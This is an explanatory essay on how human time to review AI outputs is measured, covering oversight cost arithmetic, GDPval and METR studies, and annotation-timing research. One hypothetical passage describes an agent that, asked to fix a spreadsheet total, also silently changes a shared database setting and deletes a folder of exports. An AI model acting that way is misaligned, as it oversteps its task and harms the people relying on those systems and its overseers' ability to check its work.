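# Errors in measuring how long people take to evaluate AI work

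## What is being timed when a person reviews AI work

In human review of AI work, a person examines something an AI system has produced and decides whether it is good enough to use. The work may be a research report, a code change, or the record of a run by an agent (a language model connected to tools that carries out many steps on its own). The *oversight cost* is all the human time spent checking and repairing the work, together with the price of that time. People state it per output or per *usable verdict*, a finished judgment that meets the review's standard.

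In its simplest form the cost is a product of three numbers:

oversight cost = number of outputs × human minutes per output × price per minute

The outputs are easy to count, and the price of the reviewer's time can come from a payslip or wage statistics. The minutes are harder to measure, and any error in them carries over to the total, so minutes that are 40% too low make the cost 40% too low. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe setting groups of agents to work for a few weeks on optimisation theory and the physical sciences, which produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. They assumed that reviewing each of the 53 items would take three working days, or about 160 working days in total, which is more than seven months of full-time work for one person. They say they do not know how long an item takes on average, and they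 think three days is more likely too short than too long. At one day per item the total would be 53 working days, and at six it would be 318.

Older work on the cost of labelling data uses the same calculation. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a method that multiplies the expected time for one label by the annotator's pay per unit of time. The method estimates that time from the document's length, assuming that everyone reads the same number of words per minute. The survey criticises this assumption because annotators differ in speed. Both the arithmetic and the objection carry over to AI review. Estimating time from length has a further problem with AI output. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer synthesis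 of familiar material may be easy to assess. Someone therefore has to time actual reviews and decide when to start and stop the clock.

### One review from start to finish

A *review* is one person's attempt, successful or not, to reach a verdict on one piece of AI work. In an invented but ordinary case, a company assigns an analyst to review a 40-page market report written by an agent. One evening she reads the opening pages on her tablet for 20 minutes. At 9:00 the next morning she opens the review in the company's review tool and spends 10 minutes reading the instructions and the request that the agent received. She reads the report until 9:55, then opens the cited sources in a browser and compares them with the claims until a meeting interrupts her from 10:40 to 11:25. After the meeting she recalculates a table for 25 minutes and finds two wrong figures. She weighs her findings, decides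 at 12:00 to reject the report, writes her justification and submits it at 12:15. After lunch she spends 50 minutes correcting the figures and the paragraphs that depend on them.

She could also have sent the report back to the agent. She would then have spent only a few minutes on repair, writing down what to fix, and the new version would have needed another review.

| Duration | What it means | Where it runs in the example | Minutes |
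|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | The time a person needs to do the task from scratch | Nowhere: the analyst never wrote the report herself | 960, if she would need two working days |
| Verification time | The working time a person needs to decide whether a finished output is acceptable, at a stated detection rate | From the evening reading to the decision at 12:00, without the meeting | 155 |
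| Grading time | The time taken to score or rank outputs, which need not involve finding their errors | From the evening reading to 9:55, had the company asked only for a score | 75 |
| Repair time | The time taken to correct or redo an output that a review has rejected | After lunch | 50 |
| Elapsed time | Clock time from opening a review to submitting it, pauses included | 9:00 to 12:15 | 195 |
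| Active time | The part of elapsed time that the reviewer spends on the review, plus any work on it outside the tool | 9:00 to 12:15 without the meeting, plus the evening before | 170 |

Each of these times is the right measure for some question. Suppose the analyst costs the company $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, and a thousand reports like this one arrive in a year. Reviewing them then costs $75,000 a year by grading time, $155,000 by verification time and $195,000 by elapsed time. Using her completion time by mistake would give $960,000.

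Some of the boundaries are a matter of choice. The 10 minutes spent reading instructions count as verification time in a one-off review, but an analyst who checks fifty reports under the same instructions reads those instructions only once. Writing the justification does not help her decide, so it falls outside verification time, but a company that requires written reasons still pays for the writing. Active time is therefore better for budgeting, and verification time is better for measuring how hard it is to tell a good report from a bad one. The definition includes "at a stated detection rate" because a reviewer can always finish sooner by finding fewer errors. Even careful reviewers miss some. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts who judged claims from AI-written reports in their own specialities reached only 60.8% accuracy on the claims used to test them.

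Published studies differ in what they count as review time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations and estimated what a professional would save by letting a model try first. Professionals reported how long the tasks took them, an average of 404 minutes over 220 tasks, and others in the same occupation validated those reports. For review time, Patwardhan and colleagues used 109 minutes, the average that monitoring software recorded while experts graded the work. At median wages, the two times are worth $361 and $86. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that this estimate uses grading time in place of review time. The estimate also has no separate time for repair. When the model's work falls short, Patwardhan and colleagues add the full time for doing the task by hand.

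Grading can be quick because it requires less work than checking. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts read three AI-written research reports on the same question and awarded them gold, silver and bronze by preference. This took 45 to 50 minutes on average, or roughly 16 minutes a report. The experts checked citations in a separate exercise, where they picked five to eight central claims from each report and compared them with the evidence. The 16 minutes is therefore not a measure of how long it takes to find out whether a report is right.

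Other studies time checking and fixing together. *HANSEL* (2026) gave 14 people a web-browsing agent's answers to everyday questions, half of them wrong, and asked them to submit a correct answer by either accepting the agent's or revising it. With an ordinary chat interface, they took an average of 168 seconds from start to submission in the trials that ended in a correct answer. When the agent was wrong, this time includes both checking and fixing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) deliberately proposes a combined duration, "time-to-review-and-patch", which is how long staff take to review and adequately mitigate a problem once an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. A surge of flags lengthens this duration because a small team cannot get to them all. It is therefore a sensible measure of whether help comes in time, but a poor measure of the staff time each flag takes, because it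 includes time when the flag is waiting in the queue and nobody is working on it.

Review time also depends on how many people review the work. In *ReportLogic* (2026), annotators read a question and its context, compared two AI-written reports one quality at a time, and chose a verdict for each quality and overall. An expert then reviewed the whole case, including the annotators' reasons. The human time per output is therefore the sum of several reviews. The annotators earned about $28 per case, but the time they spent can't be determined from that payment.

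All six durations exclude the time before there is a draft to review. Lijo counts the minutes a worker spends specifying the task and waiting for the draft separately from the minutes spent checking and repairing it, and adds another term for the loss an undetected error causes later. Specifying and waiting are not part of review time, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to use AI at all.

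### How people measure the minutes

The simplest instrument is a timer that the reviewer or an observer starts and stops. It counts all the time between start and stop, so it includes breaks unless someone remembers to pause it.

A *log* is a duration computed from events that software recorded, such as clicks, page loads and submissions. The result depends heavily on the rule for turning events into minutes. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling videos, some of them with labels suggested by software, measured elapsed time from the first load of the task to its submission. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted something nearer to active time for seven staff members who worked with coding agents. It added up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message, counting each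 window once even if the person was busy in several sessions. Those staff members were producing software, and the rule would work badly for reviewers because it would miss windows in which they read without typing a message.

Screen recordings show what a reviewer did, including work in other programs, but someone has to watch them and classify the activity. Two researchers did this for *HANSEL*. People reached a correct answer with the ordinary interface in 42 trials, but stayed within it throughout in only 2 of them. In the others, they used a browser, sometimes to repeat the agent's steps one by one.

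A diary is a record that the worker keeps during the work. In a separate experiment on productivity, METR (2026) had software developers record their own time for each task. Some found this difficult when they used agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent was running. These developers were also doing tasks rather than checking finished ones, but a reviewer with several agent runs open at once would have the same difficulty deciding which minutes belong to which run.

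The easiest measurement to collect is an estimate from memory. For its study of coding agents, METR asked several staff members, at the end of the working day or the start of the next, how many times faster they had finished their work with the agent than they would have without it. Diary entries and estimates from memory are both *self-reports*, in which the person who did the work states how long it took or how much time they saved.

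Recorded review times can sometimes be checked against a measure that doesn't require timing. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), people corrected the output of a program that analyses the grammar of medieval Latin. Their time was recorded coarsely, as a single elapsed total for each round of corrections, excluding the hours spent on tooling and data conversion. So the researchers also computed the share of words whose analysis the correctors had changed, which anyone can recompute from the files. This share closely tracked the recorded times. However, it measures how much repair the output needed, so it can't show how much effort went into a review that accepts the output unchanged.

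Long outputs make these measurement problems worse. A budget of 40 hours covers 160 reviews of 15 minutes each, or 20 reviews of two hours. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the average of the 20 long reviews is nearly three times as uncertain, relative to its size, even if long and short reviews vary by the same proportion. Long reviews probably vary more. Among the 220 *GDPval* tasks, half took a professional five hours or less, a quarter took ten hours or more, and the longest took 100. Those are times for doing the work, and review times may vary less, but they are unlikely to be about the same for every task. When a few very long reviews make up much of the total time, the median review time is a poor guide to the total cost. The cost product has to be calculated from the mean, which will usually be higher than the median.

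Breaks make elapsed time longer than active time. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) reports that annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to compare a pair of peer reviews of scientific papers, depending on length and technical complexity, and that the researchers capped the work at six hours a day to limit fatigue. The texts in that study came from human reviewers, but people who check AI reports get tired too. An annotator could compare nine to twelve pairs in a six-hour day and finish each one without a break, but a review that takes three working days has to include breaks. If the reviewer opens it on Monday at 9:00 and submits it on Wednesday at 17:00, the elapsed time is 56 hours, but the active time is at most 24 hours, assuming eight-hour days. Longer reviews are also likely to involve more work outside the tool. Even in the *HANSEL* tasks, which had a five-minute limit, people with the ordinary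 interface left it in nearly every trial that ended in a correct answer, and a 40-page report with dozens of sources gives reviewers many more occasions to do so.

People make four errors when choosing which review time to use in a cost calculation. They use the time needed to do a task instead of the time needed to check the result. They treat remembered durations as if software had logged them. They assume that reviewers whose pay rewards speed work at the pace of a careful review. And they average only the finished reviews, leaving out *censored reviews*, which stopped before a verdict and so provide only a lower limit on the time they would have taken.

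## Time to complete a task and time to verify the result

Completion times are easier to find than verification times. Consultancies use them to bill clients, managers use them to plan, and some AI benchmarks publish them. A company that has just started using AI has no similar record of how long checking its output takes. People who need to estimate review time are therefore tempted to multiply the completion time by some fraction. If a person needs ten hours to write a report, and they assume checking takes a fifth as long, they budget two hours for review.

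Written out, the shortcut is:

verification time = c × completion time

where c is the same for every task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of how much human effort remains when AI does part of a job, uses a rule of this kind for routine work that software can't check, such as standard reports. Review effort there is a constant multiplied by the effort the task requires. For frontier research, the model also adds the share of the task that is new, because a person has to specify that part. For routine bug fixes that software can check, it drops the proportion and treats human effort as roughly the same at any task size. So even a model built on fixed fractions needs different ones for different kinds of work, and someone still has to find out what they are.

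### What the shortcut assumes

Estimating review time as a small fraction of task time makes sense only if the reviewer can check the output without redoing the work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives two examples where this is possible. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) adds code that a reviewer can run and a web address that a reviewer can click. These examples support using a small fraction, but not any particular value. Checking a Sudoku may take a few per cent of the time needed to solve it, while a quick look at the website takes far less than a thousandth of the engineers' time. A quick look also won't necessarily reveal whether the site leaks its users' passwords.

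In other cases the reviewer has to repeat much of the work. Celik and Al-Hashimi write that a reviewer may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result, consult another expert or run an experiment to establish that an AI contribution to research is reliable. The reviewer spends this time even if the contribution turns out to be sound. Checking can also be harder than doing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that this is likely when there is an adversary, because the check then has to hold for every possible input. For example, a programmer can write a login page that works for ordinary users in an afternoon, but showing that no attacker can get past it may take much longer.

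The shortcut is also accurate only if review time grows in proportion to the length of the task. Every review has parts, such as reading the instructions and opening the files, that take the same time whatever the size of the task. Suppose that these parts take 10 minutes and the rest of the review takes 10% of the completion time. A 30-minute task then needs 13 minutes of review, which is 43% of the completion time, and a ten-hour task needs 70 minutes, which is 12%. Other parts of a review can grow faster than the task. To check whether the sections of a report contradict each other, a reviewer has 45 pairs to compare if there are 10 sections, and 190 if there are 20. Celik and Al-Hashimi expect more capable models to produce more of this interconnected material. They say evaluation time depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and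 what is at stake. Two tasks of the same length can differ in all of these.

Finally, a single fraction assumes that good and bad outputs take equally long to check. A reviewer who may stop at the first serious error can reject a bad report quickly, but has to read a good one to the end. Suppose that acceptance takes 120 minutes and rejection takes 40. If 40% of reports are good, the average review takes 72 minutes. If the AI improves and 80% are good, the average rises to 104 minutes, although the completion time has not changed. Review time can also fall as the AI improves. In Lijo's proposed checking model, a reviewer who knows that the AI makes fewer errors decides to spend less time looking for them.

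Bad output can also slow people down by making them suspicious of it. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for information in videos, some of them with an AI assistant. The assistant generally made them faster. But when it gave deceptive answers, people in the third round took 1.5% longer on short videos than people who had only the video. On long videos they took 24.1% less time, a smaller saving than assistance otherwise gave. The paper suggests that some participants may have distrusted the answers and spent extra time verifying them. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the experiment timed only the task as a whole. The participants were doing a task with AI help rather than reviewing finished output, but the explanation would apply to reviewers too.

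### Three hard cases

The first case is a code change covered by tests that the team has good reason to trust. The reviewer runs the tests, checks the results and accepts the change after 10 minutes. If a programmer would have needed 30 minutes to write the change, the review took 33% of the completion time. For a change that would have needed 8 hours, the review took 2%. A team that applied the 33% figure from small changes to the 8-hour change would overestimate its review time by a factor of 16.

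When unit tests are used to verify code, most of the verification time goes into making the tests trustworthy. *LLM's Verification Problem* suggests that unit tests written by a language model can, to an extent, verify larger systems almost automatically. But a wrong test can pass wrong code, so someone has to review the tests too. If that review takes four hours, it adds 2.4 minutes per change when the tests cover a hundred changes, but the full four hours when they cover only one. The verification time per change therefore depends on how often the team can reuse the tests, which is unrelated to how long a change takes to write.

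The fraction is quite different for a long report when the reviewer must open every citation. The analyst in the earlier example spent 155 minutes verifying a market report that would have taken her 960 minutes to write, so her fraction was 16%. But she compared only some of the claims with their sources. If the report has 60 citations, and it takes four minutes to open each source and find the relevant passage, the citations alone take 240 minutes, or 25% of her completion time. An agent given the same request might produce a report with 180 citations, which would take her 720 minutes, or 75%. Completion time depends only on the task and the person, so it would still be 960 minutes, the time she would need to write her own report. Verification time also depends on what the AI produced.

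Clicking on a link, as *LLM’s Verification Problem* recommends, shows only that the page exists. To find out whether the page supports the claim, the analyst has to read it, as she would have if she had written the report herself. For this part of the work, reviewing saves her the time of searching for sources and writing, but not of reading. She can save more time by checking only a sample of the citations, but then she accepts the rest unread.

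In an agent run, some of what needs checking may not be in the output. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a wrong total in a sales spreadsheet. The agent returns a corrected spreadsheet, but it has also changed a setting in a shared database and deleted a folder of old exports. Neither change is visible in the spreadsheet, and a reviewer who looks only there accepts the work after five minutes. To find the side effects, she has to read the record of the run. If the agent took 600 actions and she needs 15 seconds for each, that takes 150 minutes. An employee might have fixed the spreadsheet in an hour, so verification takes 8% of the completion time if she checks only the output and 250% if she checks the run.

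The employee's hour includes no such checking, because people generally know which folders they have deleted. The review could also be much shorter if the company's systems automatically listed every change the agent had made. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model of automation, gives each task separate costs to automate and to verify. The cost to verify depends partly on feedback latency, the delay before anyone can see whether the work was good. Better observation and auditing can shorten this delay. If nobody needs the deleted exports until the annual audit, someone who checks only the spreadsheet will not discover the damage before then.

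### What GDPval measured

*GDPval* seems to provide the fraction that the shortcut needs, since its review time of 109 minutes is 27% of its completion time of 404 minutes. Whether anyone should reuse that fraction depends on how Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI obtained the two times.

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 years on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the completion times, although validated, are self-reported and could be too high or too low. The paper also gives a different average for the 220 tasks, 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes. If the average is 569 minutes, verification time would be 19% of completion time.

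Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the average grading time of 109 minutes using only the first time each expert graded a given question, when the request and files were new to that expert. The experts did not know who or what had produced the work. They ranked two or more deliverables for the same request and wrote detailed reasons for their ranking.

Ranking deliverables is different from certifying that they are free of error. A grader can prefer a spreadsheet with one wrong total to one with three, or a tidy but wrong report to an untidy and wrong one. Besides correctness, the graders often considered structure, style, format and relevance, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. This agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors they found, since two experts can agree on a ranking and overlook the same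 mistake.

It is unclear whether the graders' 109 minutes is too long or too short as an estimate for a real review. The graders read at least two deliverables and wrote down their reasons, while a reviewer at work often reads one and writes little. But the graders could stop once they knew which deliverable they preferred, and a reviewer who has to answer for the result can't. These differences may not cancel out, so I think the number is best treated as the time a careful comparison takes.

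GDPval's own figures also give a small reason to doubt that review takes a constant fraction of completion time. At each occupation's median wage, review costs $86 on average and completion costs $361, so review costs 24% as much as completion. If review took 27% of the completion time in every task, it would also cost 27% as much. Unless the averages cover different sets of tasks, the fraction must vary between tasks and tend to be lower where wages are higher.

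### From 100 times faster to 1.12 times faster

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, claims that frontier models can complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The announcement says that these figures cover only the model's running time and price, not human oversight, repeated attempts or the work of putting the output to use. For GPT-5, the paper gives a speed ratio of 90, or about 4.5 minutes of model time for 404 minutes of expert time.

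Patwardhan and colleagues then work out what happens if an expert lets the model try once, reviews the draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is:

model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × completion time

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's, and it stands in for the chance that the draft is usable. For GPT-5 it was 39%, so the expert redoes 61% of the tasks. The speedup is the completion time divided by the expected time:

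404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 / 360 = 1.12

The expert saves 44 minutes per task on average. Of the 360 minutes that remain, 246 go to redoing failed tasks, 109 to review and 4.5 to the model. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, each usable draft takes 113.5 / 0.39 = 291 minutes, and the speedup is 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup by model time alone | Speedup with one try, then redo | Speedup with repeated tries |
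|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is the fastest of these models when only model time is counted, but it is the only one that makes the expert slower when the time spent reviewing and redoing its work is included. It produces a draft in about a minute, but the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft and then usually has to do the task anyway.

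Lijo shows how much the 1.12 depends on the assumption that a failed draft is worthless. Suppose instead that every failed draft takes no time to fix, or that every draft is good enough to use. The expert then spends time only on the model and the review:

404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

The speedup in this workflow therefore lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a perfect model can't exceed 3.56 unless it runs faster or the review takes less time. A faster model hardly helps, because the review takes 24 times as long as GPT-5 does, and even an instant model would only raise the limit to 404 / 109, or about 3.7.

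Some evidence from the paper suggests that the true value is between the two figures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", 23% were that the model's work was better after all, and the most common rating was "acceptable but weaker than the human's". If only the bad and catastrophic deliverables needed redoing, the expert would redo 18% of all tasks instead of 61%, and the speedup would be about 2.2. This calculation is rough because it assumes that one review reliably identifies those deliverables.

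Both ends of Lijo's range also depend on the 109 minutes being correct. In the pessimistic scenario, where GPT-5 gets one try and a person redoes the whole task if it fails, the model saves time only if the review takes less than 0.39 × 404 − 4.5 = 153 minutes. If proper verification takes 40% longer than grading did, the expected saving disappears, and the upper end of the range falls from 3.56 to 2.56. Using the other average completion time, 569 minutes, would change the range to 1.24 to 5.0. The uncertainty about the times is therefore large enough to determine whether the model saves any time in the pessimistic scenario.

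Patwardhan and colleagues give reasons why their estimate could be too unfavorable or too favorable to the model. They leave out the time spent reviewing a human professional's work, although supervisors commonly review it, and they ignore the possibility that this work is also unsatisfactory. They think that the calculation with repeated tries is too hard on the model, because professionals would improve their instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing the same task. But they also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields. Raters judged GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic about 3% of the time. The formula also assumes that every review is perfect, so it doesn't account for errors that the expert overlooks.

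### Comparing doing and checking on the same tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded times for the same 220 tasks. One group of experts worked without AI. Others used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window, and their time includes writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting. After weighting occupations by economic importance, Zeinali and colleagues found that experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, a speedup of 1.3. Working with AI can still take longer on some tasks.

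The 1.3 falls within Lijo's range, which is mildly reassuring, though the models and the way of working were different. These experts steered the AI as it worked rather than judging a finished output, so the 23% is not a verification time. The records split the unaided experts' time into reading the request, using the source files, carrying out the task and checking the result. Completion time therefore already includes some checking of one's own work, and a company that replaces this work with AI output and a review doesn't add all of the review time to its costs.

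Zeinali and colleagues also caution that comparing an AI output with an expert's deliverable shows only relative quality. They do not assume that GDPval's expert deliverables are free of errors. An AI output can be preferred to a flawed expert deliverable and still fail a review.

The clearest case of checking that takes about as long as doing the task comes from medicine. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. Writing such a report by hand typically takes 15 minutes or more. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average and found no critical safety problem, but they reported no time saving. They rated the saving 4.79 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant the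 same as writing by hand. The three physicians' own averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reviewing a report took about as long as writing one by hand. They attribute this to professional responsibility, since a physician who signs a report has to check all of it, however accurate the AI usually is. Another possible explanation is that most of the work on a short report may be looking through medication lists, measurements and a conversation, which the physician has to do whether writing the report or checking it. The physicians rated the time saved, but nobody measured it. A rating of 4.79 can't be converted into minutes, and with only 24 cases the study could easily miss a moderate difference.

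GDPval's graders took 27% of the stated completion time, while Zhang's physicians felt that they took about 100%. Neither figure cleanly measures verification time, but a time budget based on one would be badly wrong for the other. For a 15-minute report, the budget would be about four minutes at 27% and 15 minutes at 100%.

### What a time horizon says about checking

The time horizon, a well-known measure of AI progress, is based on how long people take to complete tasks, but it is easy to mistake for information about how long checking takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, describes the measure. METR finds out how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In a January 2026 note, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence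 interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. This means the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes. The horizon is not the time the model spends working, since models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can solve.

METR's 50% time horizon doesn't measure how long a person needs to find out which half of a model's attempts succeeded. METR designs its tasks to be graded automatically and leaves the reviewer's time out of the calculation. If a model's horizon doubles from five hours to ten, expecting the review time to double as well assumes that review takes a fixed fraction of task time. With good tests, the review might take no longer than before. If the longer tasks involve many more actions with side effects, it might take more than twice as long. METR warns in a note that doubling the horizon doesn't double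 the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more human work.

Completion times are uncertain, so a review time calculated as a fraction of them is uncertain too. According to the note, different reasonable conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. One such convention is how to treat the times of people who failed the task, which METR leaves out. Estimates by people who didn't do the task can be further off. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems used to test AI models, contractors estimated how long each problem would take to fix. METR had people attempt four problems estimated at less than 15 minutes, and they took 32.9 minutes on average (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times). They lacked the context of the software's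 regular developers, which probably explains part of the difference. METR timed people fixing problems, not checking fixes, but a company that sets aside a fifth of the completion time for review would allow less than 3 minutes based on the contractors' estimate and 6.6 minutes based on the measured time.

METR says that measuring how much a given horizon speeds up research would require data on how long a person spends instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. The data would have to cover specific combinations of task length and AI horizon. Checking time would then depend on both the task and the AI, and there is no reason to expect it to take the same fraction of the time in every combination. METR considers this a difficult measurement that needs much richer data than its benchmark provides, and suggests using screen recordings or code editor logs.

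## Reported time and logged time

Suppose the analyst's manager wants to know how long her review of the market report took. He can ask her for three kinds of self-report. For a *noted duration*, she writes down her minutes while she works, looking at a clock when she starts and stops and subtracting her breaks. For a *recalled duration*, she says a week later how long the review took, so she has to reconstruct a morning she may not have timed. For a *judged saving*, she says how much time the agent saved her, which means comparing the review with the time she would have needed to write the report herself. She never observed that time, because she didn't write the report.

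Her estimate of the time saved can therefore be wrong even if her memory is perfect. She spent 170 minutes on the review and 50 on repairs. She will say that the agent saved her 500 minutes if she believes that writing the report herself would have taken 12 hours, and 740 minutes if she believes that it would have taken 16.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR that collected both the times developers noted for their work and their estimates of how much time AI saved. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with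 and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (METR's confidence interval is 2% to 39%). The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for issue difficulty, and a plain ratio of averages gives a larger slowdown. At these rates, an issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80, so a schedule based on their estimates would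 allow a third too little time.

The 19% itself rests on self-reports, so anyone who rejects all self-reports because of this trial would have to reject its main result too. Developers recorded how long they spent on each issue before and after a colleague reviewed their code. Their instructions were to count only active time. If they worked on an issue for two and a half hours spread over a week, they were to record two and a half hours. If they then waited three days for a colleague's comments and spent 20 minutes on changes, they were to add only the 20 minutes.

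Developers' estimate of the time AI saved them came from one question in an exit survey. They entered a single number for the whole study, with 2 meaning AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last issue. By then each had finished about 15 issues on average, some with AI and some without, but never the same issue both ways. To answer from evidence, they would have had to sort their own time notes into two groups and correct for difficulty, as the researchers did. Most people would answer from an impression, and a 19% difference is hard to notice among 15 issues of very different lengths.

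The developers had a fair idea of which issues would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times, possibly because they assumed that work that felt easier was also faster. One developer told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, although others noticed no difference in effort. If people judge time savings by effort, which the trial didn't test, a reviewer who finds reading an AI report less tiring than writing one would also overstate the time saved.

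For the issues with screen recordings, Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from both the length of the recordings and the developers' notes, and got 25% and 24%. The notes therefore seem reliable enough for comparing work with and without AI. A company that budgets for reviews also needs the durations themselves to be accurate, which this agreement doesn't establish. The slowdown is a ratio, so it would be the same if every developer had noted 20% too many minutes in both conditions.

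To find out how developers spent their time, the researchers classified the activity in 128 recordings, 143 hours in all, at a resolution of about ten seconds. They then excluded recordings that were broken for more than 10% of their length, showed forbidden use of AI, or differed in length from the reported time by more than 20%. This left 74. At least three of the 54 excluded recordings involved forbidden use of AI, so at most 51 of the 128 (40%) differed from the reported time by more than 20%. The real share may be much lower. A difference also doesn't always mean that the reported time was wrong, because a recording keeps running while a developer is idle, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review.

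The participants were writing software with AI help, not judging finished AI output, and they used tools from early 2025 (METR now thinks newer tools probably do save developers time). The difference between the kinds of self-report still applies to review, because a reviewer can time the review but not the work that the AI made unnecessary. In the trial's 44 usable recordings of work with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. That share is fairly small, given that 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. But they knew the project well and were checking pieces of their own work in progress, while a separate reviewer would have to learn the context first.

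In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), staff members' own estimates of their speedup were all below the values METR computed from transcripts of the same work, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people in the analysis. But the time without AI was also an estimate here. A language model read a summary of each transcript and guessed how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its guesses typically differed from 34 estimates by people by a factor of two to three, and most were longer, so METR treats the computed values as soft upper bounds. Because nobody did the same tasks without the agent, the staff's own estimates may have been correct, too low or still too high.

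### Forty annotators and an hour of video

Researchers can also compare people's memory with logs for each activity within a task. *Characterizing Time Spent in Video Object Tracking Annotation Tasks* (Rechkemmer, Williams and colleagues, 2023) did this with 40 full-time data annotators in India who worked for a large technology company. The annotators drew boxes around vehicles in a video of 1,000 frames, about 33 seconds of driving, using software they already knew from their jobs. Each annotator set a one-hour timer and submitted whatever they had finished when it ended. The software logged their actions, and afterwards they ranked the activities from most to least time-consuming.

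| Activity | Average rank (1 = most time) | Average time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming and panning | 3.40 | Counted but not timed |
| Playing the video | 3.40 | 197 seconds |
| Getting to understand the task beforehand | 3.78 | None |
| Creating annotations | 3.90 | 86 seconds, for boxes drawn by hand |
| Editing annotations | 4.50 | 727 seconds |
| Getting to understand the task while working | 5.23 | None |
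| Reviewing annotations | 5.25 | None |
| Deleting annotations | 6.55 | Counted but not timed |

Annotators ranked playing the video joint first and editing fifth, although the log shows an average of 727 seconds of editing, more than three times the playback time. They may have underrated editing because it came in short bursts. They made 380 edits on average, at about two seconds each. The 727 seconds seems to be a simple average of two group averages, 905 seconds for the 14 more experienced annotators and 548 for the other 26. Weighting by group size gives 673 seconds, still more than three times the playback time.

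Rechkemmer and colleagues write in their discussion that annotators underestimated their editing time by a factor of three. The rankings can't support that, because annotators never estimated minutes. An annotator could rank editing fifth and still believe, almost correctly, that it took ten minutes, as long as four other activities seemed to take longer. "Playing the video" may also mean different things in the rankings and the log. The log counts time in which frames loaded one after another with no other action in between. Annotators also stepped back a frame 695 times on average, and some may have counted all that watching and rewatching as playing the video.

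Some differences that were large in the log also did not show up in the surveys. Half of the annotators had to box only vehicles that met several conditions, such as having their brake lights on at some point in the video. On average, they spent 15 seconds drawing boxes by hand, compared with 157 for the other half, and 291 seconds playing the video, compared with 103. Yet the two groups' answers about how they had spent their time did not differ significantly. The answers were on a five-point scale, and with 20 people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

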